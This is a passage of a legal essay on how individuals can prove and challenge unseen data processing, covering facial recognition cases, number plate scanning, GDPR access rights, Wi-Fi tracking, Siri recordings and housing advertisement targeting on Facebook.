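South Wales Police argued that a scan without a match involved no personal data, since the force could not name anyone who was not on its watchlist. The High Court, which heard the case first, rejected this in 2019. It held that the software had processed Bridges's personal data because the information distinguished him from everyone else, whether or not the police knew his name. It also held that capturing and processing biometric data engages Article 8 of the Convention, even if it lasts only a moment. So the law treats the scan as singling a person out, even though the force may be unable to say afterwards whether it scanned that person.

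### Deletion as a safeguard

Bridges lost in the High Court but won on appeal. According to the High Court's summary in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the appeal judges found that the rules South Wales Police was following did not make clear whom the police could put on a watchlist, since one category covered anyone "where intelligence is required", and set no criteria for where the cameras could go. The judges held that this left individual officers too much discretion for the interference to be "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires.

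The appeal judges, however, regarded it as "crucial" that the system erased the data of unmatched people automatically and almost instantly, before any human could look at it, and they said that police policy should make this a clear requirement. They also rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They considered its effect negligible for someone who was not on the watchlist and whom nobody stopped. In their view, the scanning of many other people did not give that effect more weight, because weighing it was a matter of "judgment not multiplication".

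The ruling leaves an ordinary passer-by with a right that is hard to use. The scan interferes with her private life, but the police must destroy the best evidence of it, and a court will give the interference very little weight. Better proof would help her get a hearing but would do little to help her win, because Bridges won on the defects in the rules, not on anything the scan had done to him.

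### *Thompson and Carlo*: a challenge to the policy

The claimants in the next major case were also unusually well placed to show they were affected. Shaun Thompson walked past police cameras near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024, and the software matched him with his brother, for whom a court had issued an arrest warrant. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch and had gone to observe police using the cameras. The Metropolitan Police accepted that both had victim status.

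Their original claims concerned the force's earlier policy. In December 2024 the two sides agreed to end those claims, and the force agreed to pay a settlement to Thompson, the claimant whom the software had matched and the police had stopped. The remaining challenge was to a new policy from September 2024, and it did not depend on proof of any particular scan.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court upheld that policy. The claimants accepted that the police may use facial recognition and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges had only to decide whether it left officers free to act arbitrarily. The policy allows the cameras in three situations:

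- at hotspots for crime or missing persons;
- to protect critical infrastructure, or public events where intelligence suggests a threat;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a person eligible for the watchlist will be nearby.

A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that police district. The force finds hotspots by laying a fixed grid of hexagons over London and scoring each hexagon. An officer who wants to use the cameras must apply in writing, and an authorising officer must consider whether the deployment is proportionate. The judges held that these rules were clear enough and did not have the gaps found in *Bridges*.

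According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges excluded substantial parts of Carlo's statements for the claimants, or gave them no weight, because they were opinion and advocacy rather than evidence of fact. They also refused to admit reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, whose analysis the claimants used to argue that the police could choose virtually any busy part of London for the cameras. The judges thought the reach of the cameras did not help them decide whether the policy was lawful.

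A claimant who challenges written rules needs no record of her own scan, but evidence of what the police do in practice may be irrelevant. William Page of Birmingham Law School gives an example on the law blog Inforrm. The claimants suspected that the force had reused a watchlist in different places, because two lists were exactly the same size. The judges accepted that this might have happened but regarded it as a question about how officers applied the policy, which was outside the case. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculative.

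Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for it. No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026.

Under the Metropolitan Police policy, however, authorising officers are to assume that Article 8 is engaged whenever someone passes the cameras. On that basis, a passer-by would need to show only that she walked past, not what the software did with her face.

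Even that would be hard to prove from police data. The force deletes its data on much the same timetable as South Wales Police. The software blurs the faces of unmatched people on the officers' screens, and if the stored video is blurred too, she might have to identify herself by her clothes. The cameras also generally film a larger area than the one in which they can read faces reliably, so she could appear in the video without the software having scanned her.

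The force has detailed totals, but they would not show whether it scanned her. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces that came within range. It recorded none among 453 alerts in the rest of that year, and 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025.

The number of people in her position is growing. According to Big Brother Watch, the force scanned the faces of 4.2 million people in 2025. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London. The pilot led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. As Foot reported in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (2026), the force planned to put dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year, before Parliament had passed the dedicated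 law the government has promised.

### German number plates: does deletion mean that nothing happened?

In England, the courts accept that a scan interferes with a person's rights even if it finds no match. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took the opposite view of number plate scans in 2008, but later reversed its position in a case brought by a Bavarian motorist.

Bavarian law let the police read number plates covertly. The devices recorded each plate with the place, date, time and direction of travel, compared the plate with police records and deleted the data at once if there was no match. A motorist who drove between his homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the administrative court in Munich to order Bavaria to stop recording his plates. He showed that he drove on roads where a device might record them, but not that one ever had.

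The lower courts were willing to hear him but ruled against him. The last of them, the Federal Administrative Court, considered in 2014 what could happen when he drove past a device:

- If his plate matched nothing, the system would delete it immediately, so there would be no interference with his rights.
- If the system misread his plate and raised a false match, an officer would look at it only to correct the error and delete it, so there would again be no interference.
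- A correct match was impossible, because his plate was not in any police record.

Because the judges thought the claimant's rights could not be affected, they did not examine whether the Bavarian law was constitutional. Their reasoning would apply to any driver the police were not looking for, so in practice only the people the police wanted to find could have contested these searches. Deletion was more than a problem of evidence, because on this view he would have lost even with a photograph of the device reading his plate.

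The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) reversed that ruling on 18 December and abandoned the court's earlier position. By five votes to two, the judges held that recording and checking a plate interferes with the constitutional right to control the use of one's personal data (informational self-determination), even when there is no match and the system deletes the plate immediately.

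The judges kept an exception for data that a system picks up by accident, for purely technical reasons, and deletes anonymously without the authorities taking any interest in it. The exception does not cover innocent drivers' plates. The police want to check every passing car, because the search would not work otherwise, so they have a specific interest in each plate they record. Drivers may continue unhindered only if the police records contain nothing relevant about them. In the judges' view, the check itself restricted the driver's freedom, whatever its result.

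The judges distinguished plate readers from speed cameras, which monitor everyone's driving but record personal data only when someone breaks the limit. A facial recognition camera is more like a plate reader, because it has to compute a template from every face before it can rule out a match. The judges also mentioned that faces are more personal than number plates, which suggests that their reasoning applies at least as strongly to facial recognition.

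This also explains why the motorist did not have to prove that a device had read his plate. The judges accepted his standing because, as a road user in Bavaria, he was subject to the plate checks. They assessed the checks in the same way for everyone, whatever the result in a particular case, so what a scan of his plate had found did not affect his right to complain either.

The German judges still thought that deletion made the interference significantly less serious, as the English judges did in *Bridges*. Unlike the English judges, they gave weight to the number of people affected. A covert check on an indefinite number of people who had given no cause for it was a more serious interference, and one of considerable weight overall. It therefore needed specific grounds and had to protect something sufficiently important. The Metropolitan Police's policy is closer to the German approach than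 to *Bridges* on this point, because it makes a deployment harder to justify as the number of people affected rises.

The court found parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional, including its failure to make the police document the grounds for each use of the plate readers. The police did not have to notify drivers, even after a match. They did have to write down, in a form that others could check, the information that justified using the devices and their choice of records to search. The judges gave three reasons:

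1. Officials who have to account for a decision make it more carefully.
2. The data protection officer can supervise the searches only if there are documents to examine, and this supervision matters more where individuals have little chance of going to court.
3. Documents make it easier for an administrative court to review a search later.

Such a record contains nothing about the drivers, so the police could keep it for years without storing anybody's movements. A court could use it to decide whether the police had a good reason to be reading plates on that road, although the motorist could not learn from it whether they had read his plate.

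European regulators have since applied the same view to faces. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued guidelines on police facial recognition. The Board regards processing a face as a serious interference in itself, even if the system deletes the template as soon as it finds no match. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they make it harder for a police force in the EU to argue that deleting the template means there was no interference.

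### *Glukhin v. Russia*: inferring a scan from what followed

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights judgment that quotes those guidelines, concerned a man who had to prove that facial recognition was used in his case. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. The next day the police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. By 26 August they had his name and address, and on 30 August they arrested him at an underground station. A court fined him about €283 for demonstrating without prior notice.

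Glukhin believed that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to find him in the underground on the day of his arrest. No official document confirmed either. The judges accepted both, on the following grounds:

- Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, or to notify the person or let them see any record. He could hardly be expected to have direct proof.
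- The pictures contained nothing that would identify him, yet the police did so in less than two days.
- The police report did not explain how they had done it, and the Russian courts summarily dismissed his complaint about their methods.
- There was public information about many similar cases. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, had found signs that the police were using facial recognition against protesters while leaving it out of their paperwork.
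- The Russian government neither denied it nor offered another explanation, although the Court had asked about it specifically.
- Glukhin said that the police had told him about the cameras when they arrested him. The government defended its actions by citing a decree on cameras that identify people in the underground, which the judges read as an implicit admission that the police had used live facial recognition.

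The Court then found violations of his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call the easing of the burden of proof "an important achievement". It is, but the Court limited its conclusion to "the particular circumstances of the case", which were unusually favourable to him. The police had identified him very quickly, despite the difficulty of doing so, and the government did not explicitly deny using facial recognition.

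### Someone whom nobody stopped

The judges in *Glukhin* reasoned backwards from a quick identification to its likely cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that police can name a stranger from such pictures within two days in 80 per cent of cases with facial recognition and in 10 per cent without it. A quick identification is then eight times as likely if they used it. A judge who had initially thought it equally likely that they had or had not used it would now put the chance that they had at about 89 per cent.

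A woman who walks past a police camera without being stopped cannot tell from this whether the software scanned her. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024 rate of one false alert for every 33,435 faces, a scan of someone who is not on the watchlist has about a 99.997 per cent chance of producing no alert, which is almost the same as the 100 per cent chance if the camera misses her.

She would also find it harder to rely on the authorities' silence. The Russian government could have found out how its police identified Glukhin, but it chose not to say. A British force that has deleted the data can truthfully answer that it does not know, as South Wales Police did. A court might be reluctant to hold the deletion against the force, since the appeal judges in *Bridges* had insisted on deletion. The EU's AI Act requires some logging of matches, but she would not appear in that log either.

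In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated its older view that watching people in a public place with a camera that records nothing does not in itself interfere with private life, but that concerns arise once there is a systematic or permanent record. A government could argue that a template which exists for a fraction of a second is not such a record. That argument seems weak, because computing a template from a face goes well beyond watching, and the Court described live facial recognition as particularly intrusive in the same judgment. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez also point out that the technology cannot work without scanning everyone in the area. But Glukhin had been identified, recorded and arrested, so the Court did not have to decide how the law applies when the police delete the scan and leave the person alone.

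The judges in *Glukhin* took account of how hard the law had made it to prove a scan, and this is the more useful part of the case for her. If a court does the same for her, she can argue that she was present, without having to show that the scan had any consequence. She would need to show that the police had cameras running at a certain place and time, that she walked through the area they covered, and that the system was designed to scan everyone who did.

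The police can supply the first and last of these without identifying anyone. The Metropolitan Police normally announces deployments in advance and must keep logs of how it plans and carries them out. Her presence is harder to show because she has to prove it herself. A card payment or train ticket might show that she was in the right street, and her phone's location history might show her route, though giving it to the court could reveal much more about her movements than the scan did. She may be able to use the cameras' layout and the number of faces they scanned to estimate the chance that they scanned hers. Fixed cameras would make this easier if she lives or works nearby, since she could rely on a regular walk to the station instead of proving where she was on one particular afternoon.

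## Companies that cannot tell whose data they processed

Even undisputed proof that a company scanned someone's face may not be enough to win a lawsuit. Clayton Zellmer has never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software analysed his face to see whether it could suggest a name. Facebook, now called Meta, did not deny this. Zellmer lost because the judges decided that the numbers Facebook computed from his face were not the kind of data the law protects.

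He sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers "biometric identifiers" such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but not photographs. He relied on two of its rules:

- Under section 15(b), a private company must get a person's written consent before it collects their biometric data, after telling them in writing why it wants the data and for how long.
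- Under section 15(a), a company that possesses such data must publish a schedule for destroying it once it has served its purpose, and no later than three years after the company's last dealings with the person.

### *Zellmer v. Meta*

Judge Nelson, in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), wrote for a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. He described four stages in Tag Suggestions, the Facebook feature that proposed names for people in photographs:

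1. Detection. The software looked for faces in an uploaded photograph and cropped each one it found.
2. Alignment. It centred each face, turned it to the front and scaled it to a standard size. If this failed, it went no further.
3. Representation. It computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image of the face.
4. Classification. It compared the signature with stored "face templates", which Facebook made only for its own users. It checked only users who had switched on face recognition and were connected to the person who uploaded the photograph. It then deleted the signature, whether or not it had found a match.

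A face signature existed for "only a tiny fraction of a second". The process closely resembles a police deployment of facial recognition, except that faces are compared with those of the uploader's friends instead of a watchlist. However, Edward Bridges had only his own word that he had walked past the cameras in Cardiff, while Zellmer could point to particular photographs that known software had processed.

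The trial judge had ruled that the Illinois law did not protect people who don't use Facebook, because the company could not get consent from every stranger who appeared in a picture. The appeals panel disagreed, reasoning that the statute forbids collecting "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent, so it must protect people who are not customers, even if that is inconvenient for the company.

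The remaining question was whether a face signature is a biometric identifier. Nelson reasoned that an identifier is "one that identifies", and that everything on the statute's list can identify a single person. A face scan therefore falls outside the law if it cannot identify the person scanned.

Meta's evidence on this point came from Gary McCoy, one of its product managers, who stated that nobody could work backwards from a signature to a face, that Facebook did not store signatures, and that non-users in photographs were anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that the software could predict age and gender from a signature and that it recorded where the face was in the photograph. The judges answered that gender only halves the number of candidates and that adding age still does not identify anyone. The software had also wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. The judges saw no factual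 dispute that needed a trial, and Meta won on section 15(b).

In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, Goldman objects that the judges confused data that identifies a person with data that can be used to identify one. Companies routinely combine datasets, and Facebook could have combined a face signature with the photograph's caption. Very little data will qualify if it has to identify someone by itself.

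The objection seems right, and the design of Tag Suggestions supports it. The software computed the same kind of signature from a Facebook user's face and used it to find the user's name, which was the feature's purpose. Whether a signature could identify someone therefore depended on what else Facebook held about them. A shop that compares every customer with a list of suspected shoplifters could make Meta's argument about everyone not on the list. However, the English High Court in *Bridges* and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took the opposite view of momentary scans.

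The panel did not decide whether a company "collects" biometric data if it creates the data and deletes it almost at once. A company whose short-lived templates can identify people therefore cannot cite *Zellmer* as authority that quick deletion exempts it from the law.

The panel held that Zellmer lacked standing under section 15(a). That section requires a company to publish a retention schedule, a duty it owes to the public in general, so he had to show that the lack of a schedule harmed him in particular. Since his face signatures were not biometric data, the judges thought he was no worse off than anyone else in Illinois. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the same court had allowed Facebook users to sue under both sections because they alleged that the company had made face templates of them.

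Goldman thinks the panel confused standing with the merits, and the panel did use its reading of the statute to decide that Zellmer could not bring the claim. As a result, a non-user in Zellmer's position cannot go to federal court to demand that the company publish a deletion schedule, which outsiders could then hold it to.

### GDPR Articles 11 and 12(2)

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and can ask it to correct or erase that data. An organisation may be unable to do so if it cannot tell which records are theirs. Articles 11 and 12(2) set out what happens then:

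1. An organisation that does not need to identify people for its own purposes need not keep or obtain extra information just to comply with the GDPR.
2. If it can demonstrate that it is unable to identify the person making a request, it does not have to grant these rights.
3. The person may then supply information that would identify them. According to Recital 57, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the organisation should not refuse to take it.
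4. The organisation can still turn the request down, but only if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person even with that information.

The organisation bears the burden of proof throughout, which should help the person asking. But only the organisation knows how its database works, so that person will find it hard to dispute what it says. The procedure also works only if some data still exists. A non-user who sent Facebook a photograph of herself could not recover a face signature that the software had deleted years earlier.

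Recital 64 applies data minimisation to this situation: an organisation should not retain personal data solely to be able to answer possible requests.

### Wi-Fi tracking on the London Underground

*When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (Veale, Binns and Ausloos, 2018) examines two organisations whose privacy measures left people unable to see their own data. The first was Transport for London (TfL), which ran a trial at 54 Underground stations from 21 November to 19 December 2016. Its Wi-Fi equipment picked up more than 500 million connection requests from passengers' phones. TfL wanted to know how people moved through the network so it could manage crowding and decide where to put shops and advertisements.

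Each request contained the phone's MAC address, a number that identifies the device. TfL combined this address *m* with a secret piece of text *s*, called a salt, and stored the output of a hash function, *H(m, s)*, instead of the address. A hash function turns any input into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Without a salt, an attacker could compute the codes for all possible MAC addresses in advance and look up which address matched a stored code.

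While TfL had the salt, it could in principle have answered an access request from a passenger who supplied her MAC address, by computing *H(m, s)* and searching for the result. It destroyed the salt on the day the trial ended. After that, TfL could no longer use her MAC address to find her data, and it announced that it could not complete any access request for data from the trial.

But the records still existed, and they were not safely anonymous. TfL apparently used one salt for the whole trial, so each phone with a fixed address kept the same code for four weeks. Earlier research had found that four points in time and space are enough to single out most people in a location dataset. Someone who knew where a passenger had been on four occasions might therefore find the rest of her journeys.

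TfL refused to release the data under freedom of information law, saying it was personal data that someone could match with other records. But it also said it could not answer access requests because it considered the data anonymous. These positions are hard to reconcile, although both let TfL withhold the data.

A passenger might have tried to use Article 11 by supplying four times and places instead of her MAC address. TfL might have found a record that fitted, but it would have needed to be sure that the record was hers, because sending her a stranger's movements would usually break data protection law. Some phones also change their MAC addresses to avoid tracking, and one experiment could re-identify such phones only about 20 to 50 per cent of the time. That rate is far too low for answering an access request, although it would be useful to someone who stole the data, because they would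 not need to be certain whose record they had.

### Siri recordings without a search tool

The second organisation was Apple, whose voice assistant Siri sent recordings of users' speech to the company's servers. In 2017, Apple stored the recordings under a random identifier created by the device, separate from the user's Apple account. It kept recordings with that identifier for six months, a copy without it for up to two years, and a small subset for longer.

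Apple's Irish subsidiary refused Veale's request for his voice recordings. The company wrote that it had "not built any tool that allows us to retrieve this data" and had no technical means of reading the identifier on his phone. Google let users search and manage their voice recordings.

Veale and colleagues found Apple's reasons weak. Databases normally come with a search function, so Apple chose to go without one. The identifier stayed the same for as long as the user left Siri switched on, and Apple used it to personalise the service. In their view, Article 11 does not excuse a company that can recognise someone well enough to serve them. Hiding the identifier from users mainly prevented them from proving that the recordings were theirs. Apple's servers also held contacts, family relationships and reminders, which even an amateur could often use to identify the user.

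The two designs had a similar effect on access rights for different reasons. TfL destroyed the key that linked passengers to their records, while Apple had the link but did not build a way to use it. A court could reasonably accept TfL's answer under Article 11 and reject Apple's.

### Three proposals

The first of three remedies that Veale and colleagues propose is a parallel system for honouring people's rights. Apple could store the links between accounts and Siri identifiers in a separate database, or let users see the identifier on their phones. Because the database would attract hackers, they also suggest giving users an encrypted copy of their recordings that only they can open. Apple could then compare that copy with its own files and erase the matches.

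They find some support for such duties in *Rijkeboer* (2009), in which a Dutch citizen asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his data. The city could answer only for the previous year because it had deleted the older entries. The EU's Court of Justice held that the right of access must cover the past, and that one year was too short unless a longer period would be an excessive burden. But the judges objected to Rotterdam keeping the underlying data for longer than the list of recipients, so the case is a weaker precedent against a company that deletes both at the same time.

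Their second proposal is that an organisation should state openly which rights its privacy measures will remove, and why, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. They concede that this may become a form-filling exercise, because the organisation need not publish the assessment and has to consult the people affected only "where appropriate".

Finally, they argue that organisations should warn people, before collecting their data, that they will not be able to see or erase it later. This is a modest demand, and the GDPR's general duty of transparency supports it. They also argue that a privacy measure can count as an automated decision about a person, which would give that person a right to have its logic explained. This is less convincing, because engineers choose such a measure once for everybody, and it is difficult to see it as a decision about anyone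 in particular.

### *EDPS v SRB*: identifiable to whom?

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), followed the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not link them to names without further information. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

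The judges made three findings:

- A comment that expresses someone's opinion relates to that person, without any further analysis of its content or purpose.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everybody in all cases. If the measures really prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them at the time of collection. What a later recipient can do is irrelevant to that duty.

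The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte, even if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte. The ruling concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same words.

If an EU transport authority repeated the London trial, it would hold the salt while collecting the data, so on this reasoning it would have to inform passengers even if it planned to destroy the salt later. The ruling is less useful for access requests, which arrive after collection, when the organisation may no longer be able to identify anyone. A recipient like Deloitte could also argue that it holds no personal data to give access to.

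### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Two of its changes would affect people trying to find out whether a company has processed their data.

The first concerned the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for an organisation just because someone else could use it to identify a person. This resembles the second finding in *EDPS v SRB*, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The change would matter to a claimant because Article 11 requires a company to prove that it cannot identify her and to consider any information she offers. If the data were not personal for the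 company, the GDPR would not apply and the company would have neither duty.

The second change would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person making it "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". According to a commentary on Mondaq, the organisation would still have to show that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive, but an accompanying recital would require it to do so only to a "reasonable level".

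People who suspect that a company has judged them often make access requests to gather evidence. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past disputes. In one of them, six Uber drivers asked how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber to disclose specified data and information about some of its automated decisions. According to the study, Uber could have resisted more easily under the proposed changes by saying that the drivers really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute works for trade unions, and nobody can test how the case would have gone, but the risk is plain from the wording of the changes.

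Member states have rejected the new definition. An early compromise text had dropped it by March 2026, which EDRi welcomed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's agreed position, announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. The Council also backed changes to how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so access rights may still become narrower.

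The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. In *Ranking* (2026), noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. Parliament must agree a position before negotiations with the Council can begin. For now, the existing definition and right of access remain in force.

### Less to leak, and less to check

The argument for these designs is strongest when the company keeps none of the data. Facebook could not leak, sell or give the police a face signature that it had already deleted. As with the police cameras, proving that non-users' faces had been processed would have required lasting records of those faces, which the Illinois law is meant to stop companies from making without consent. Even an incomplete measure can help. Veale and colleagues suspect that Apple wanted to be able to tell intelligence agencies truthfully that it could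 not find a particular user's recordings.

People have to take the company's word that it cannot tell whose data it processed. In *Zellmer*, the central facts came from a Meta employee, and Zellmer could not produce anything to contradict them. In the London and Siri cases, the data still existed and could leak, but people could no longer inspect or erase their own records. Veale and colleagues describe this as shifting the risk onto the individual, who can only hope that nobody identifies her if the data leaks.

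A company that keeps the data should therefore have to do more than one that deletes it. It could let people look up their own records using something only they hold, as with the encrypted copies proposed for Siri. If a company deletes everything immediately, an independent engineer could run test photographs through the software to check that it erases the signatures, without learning the names of the people it had scanned.

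## Advertisements that were never shown

Facebook users can ask "why am I seeing this ad?" by clicking a small symbol in the corner of an advertisement, so this option is not available to people who do not see the advertisement.

### Targeting and delivery

In targeting, an advertiser describes an audience by location, interests and sometimes age or sex. In delivery, the platform decides which people in that audience see the advertisement. Advertisers pay for a limited number of views or clicks, so most of the audience may never see it.

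Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how delivery works on Facebook and Instagram. Whenever there is a space to fill on someone's screen, Meta holds an instant auction between all the advertisements aimed at that person. Each one gets a score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

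The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely this person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

For example, if a landlord bids $2 per click and the quality score is 0.01, the landlord's advertisement for a flat scores 0.09 for a user with a predicted 4 per cent chance of clicking and 0.05 for a user with a predicted 2 per cent chance. If a shoe shop's advertisement scores 0.07 for both users, the first would see the flat and the second would see the shoes. Neither the landlord nor the second user would find out that the advertisement for the flat had been outscored.

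The predictions come from past behaviour, so they can follow race or sex even if the advertiser ignores both. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues demonstrated this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), where the advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content both skewed delivery, even when the target audience was very inclusive. With identical targeting, their advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male, and those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 per cent female.

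### *Opiotennione*: outside the audience

Neuhtah Opiotennione, who was 55, looked for a flat to rent around Washington, D.C., in 2018 and early 2019. Several property companies were advertising flats there on Facebook to people aged 50 or under. She never saw their advertisements and bought a home instead. When she learned about the age limit, she sued in federal court under local laws on discrimination and consumer protection.

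In March 2025, three Fourth Circuit judges unanimously held in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* that Opiotennione lacked standing, so she lost without a trial. The judges had to assume that her factual allegations were true, including the age limit she alleged.

Her main argument was that the companies had denied her "the same chance of receiving the ads as younger people". On this theory, the unequal treatment was itself the injury, so she did not need to show that she would have seen any particular advertisement. She also claimed that she had lost information and housing opportunities, and that the age limit stigmatised her. The judges rejected all of this on five grounds:

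1. **Nothing singled her out.** Millions of people never saw the advertisements, including many under 50. If the age limit alone were an injury, everyone outside the target group could sue.
2. **She had not asked for anything.** She did not contact the companies or claim to have used Google, a flat-hunting site or Facebook's own search. As far as these companies were concerned, her search consisted of scrolling through her News Feed.
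3. **She might not have seen the advertisements anyway.** The companies had also targeted people by other criteria, such as an interest in pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's algorithm then chose among those who qualified. It was therefore speculative that she would have seen the advertisements without the age limit.
4. **The information was public.** The advertisements linked to websites that anyone could visit, and she accepted that the companies would have rented to her if she had applied.
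5. **The stigma was abstract.** She had not seen the advertisements, and they did not mention age.

### Were the other plaintiffs so different?

Opiotennione relied on earlier cases in which courts had treated discrimination as an injury. The judges replied that each of those plaintiffs had been personally affected. This is clearly true of *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), where a man received a smaller state pension benefit than a woman in his position would have.

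In *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), a city had reserved some of its contracts for minority-owned firms. The excluded contractors did not have to show that they would have won any of them, because being unable to compete on equal terms was injury enough. Opiotennione made the same argument about advertisements. She also had more in common with the contractors than the judges acknowledged. She lived in the area, used Facebook regularly, wanted to rent and said she would have clicked, which was not true of everybody over 50.

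The remaining difference is that contractors bid for work, while Opiotennione waited for advertisements to appear. But nobody can apply to receive a Facebook advertisement, so the judges in effect required her either to take a step the system does not offer or to look for the flats elsewhere.

They also distinguished *Havens*, because the tester in that case had asked a question and been lied to. A landlord who keeps older people from hearing about a building gives them no reason to ask about it, and so is less likely to be sued. The stigma cases lead to a similar result. In *Ragin v. Harry Macklowe Real Estate* (1993), Black readers could sue over housing advertisements that appeared to express a racial preference, because they had read them. By that logic, a 55-year-old who reads "under-fifties only" has a better claim than one whom the landlord keeps from seeing the advertisement through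 a menu setting.

The third ground is the most important for automated systems. The age limit reduced Opiotennione's chance of winning a place in the auction to zero. Nobody could say whether she would have won one without the limit, but that uncertainty is only about how large her chance would have been. If it defeats standing, an advertiser becomes harder to sue just because a second, opaque filter operates after its own.

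The fourth ground is harder to answer. The flats were on open websites and the companies would have accepted her, so at worst she missed a prompt to look. That can still matter, since many people would not find the websites without advertising, which is why companies pay for it. But it is a much smaller loss than a refusal, and a judge could reasonably want some evidence that it made a difference to her.

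### *Vargas*: the same search on two accounts

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic woman with two children, was looking for a home in New York, but her searches on Facebook Marketplace returned nothing in Manhattan. In early 2019 she sat beside a white friend while both ran the same search. The friend received more housing advertisements, in places Vargas preferred.

Vargas and others sued Facebook itself. At the time, advertisers could use drop-down menus to exclude groups such as women or parents from an audience. Facebook had created the categories and decided which applied to each user, partly by inferring them from the user's activity.

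According to an order on Docket Alarm, the trial judge first told the plaintiffs to describe what only they could know, including how they had searched and how they knew what the friend saw. This was a fair request. But he dismissed their next attempt because they did not allege that suitable housing was available and being advertised on Facebook at the time. *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* (Goldman, 2021) quotes him calling this omission "fatal". Facebook was far better placed than the plaintiffs to know what its advertisers had been offering.

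In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal of the lawsuit by two votes to one. It held that a plaintiff who says an algorithm hid advertisements from her does not have to identify the ones she could not see. It also rejected Facebook's defence under section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people publish, because Facebook had built the categories and tools itself.

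Judge Owens, dissenting, pointed out that the comparison did not separate paid advertisements from ordinary users' listings. Marketplace shows both, but only paid advertisements went through the targeting tools. Facebook labels them "Sponsored", so Vargas could have said which kind her friend saw. He also thought that her search might have failed because no suitable housing was listed. The majority considered it plausible that at least one of the missing advertisements was paid. If she could not prove this later, she would lose on the merits, but that was no reason to deny her standing.

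The majority's approach gives the plaintiff a chance to obtain Facebook's records before a court decides whether she was affected. But a single search on two accounts is weak proof, because the two women differed in race and probably also in their browsing history, their friends and many other things that could affect the results.

The Fourth Circuit judges distinguished *Vargas* because Vargas had actively searched and Opiotennione had not. They were also free to disregard the decision because it came from another circuit, the Ninth, which had marked it as non-precedential. They did not discuss the fact that Opiotennione had to connect her loss to particular landlords, while Vargas needed only one missing advertisement from any landlord on the platform.

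### State and local courts

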